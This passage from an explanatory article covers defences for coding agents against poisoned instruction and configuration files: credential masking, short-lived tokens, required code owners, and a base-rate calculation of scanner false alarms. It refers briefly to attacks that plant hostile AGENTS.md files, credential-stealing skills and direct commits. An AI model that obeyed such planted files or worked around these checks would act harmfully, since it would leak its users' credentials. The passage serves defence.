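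Claude Code can instead mask a credential. The sandboxed command receives a placeholder, and a proxy outside the sandbox inserts the real value into requests to permitted sites. A hostile command could still misuse the service while the command runs, but it couldn't steal the credential. Users have to list each credential themselves because Claude Code has no built-in list. On macOS, Claude Code blocks access to credential files instead of masking them, so tools that need those files stop working.

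Short-lived credentials limit what a thief can do later, since a token that expires after an hour is useless the next day. An automated attack could still use the token within that hour, so it should also have narrow permissions, such as read access to one repository. Short-lived tokens also require developers to log in more often or run a service that issues new ones.

### Code review and required owners

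A team can also require a person to review instruction and configuration files before they take effect. Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra recommend policies that define which agent files a repository may contain, with automated peer review before anyone merges those files.

GitHub lets a project assign owners to particular files and block a merge until an owner approves. A team could assign AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md, the agents' settings folders and `.mcp.json` to two experienced developers. It should also assign them CODEOWNERS, the file that lists the owners, so that a contributor can't remove the requirement without an owner's approval.

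Requiring owners to approve changes works only if the rule applies to every way of changing the main branch. The attackers behind Miasma pushed commits directly to repositories, which a check on pull requests alone would not have stopped. Owner approval also doesn't protect someone who clones a stranger's project, because the stranger chooses the owners.

The extra work should be manageable for one project, because the instruction files that Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues collected averaged only about three to six commits each. But an urgent fix to a hook would have to wait if both owners were away, and owners who approve changes without reading them provide little protection.

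### What a scanner's alarm means

Scanners can check far more files than people can, but those that look for known patterns often miss hostile settings and instruction files because the files are technically valid. Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra describe Google's alternative, which uses AI to work out what a file would do. It flagged the malicious editor task and the credential-stealing skill described earlier. However, Google sells the scanner and chose these examples, and the article gives no detection or false-alarm rates.

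Both rates matter, because even an accurate scanner produces mostly false alarms when hostile files are rare. If a share *h* of files is hostile, and the scanner flags a share *d* of hostile files and a share *f* of harmless ones, the chance that a flagged file is hostile is:

*dh* / (*dh* + *f*(1 − *h*))

The table applies this to 10,000 files, with a scanner that catches 90% of hostile files and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. All the inputs are illustrative.

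| Share of files that are hostile | Correct alarms | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 900 | 90 | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 90 | 99 | 48% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9 | About 100 | 8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9 | About 100 | 0.9% |

Nobody knows what share of AGENTS.md files are malicious, but the unconfirmed report of 42 poisoned repositories allows a rough estimate. If each repository had one malicious AGENTS.md file, those files would amount to about 1 in 900 of the 37,500 matches that Robbes and colleagues found in October 2025. The number of AGENTS.md files has probably grown since then, which would make the share smaller.

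If 1 in 1,000 files were hostile, a company scanning 10,000 files would get about 109 alarms. At five minutes per alarm, someone would spend about nine hours finding nine hostile files, which may be worthwhile for a single audit. Deleting every flagged file automatically would remove about 11 harmless files for each hostile one. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would raise the share of alarms that are correct from 8% to 47%, while detecting every hostile file would raise it only to 9%.

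A clean result is also weaker evidence than it seems. In the same example, an unflagged file has only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being hostile, but mainly because hostile files were rare to begin with. Coding exercises from unknown recruiters carry a higher risk. If 1 in 10 were hostile, about 1 in 90 of those that passed the scan would still be hostile.
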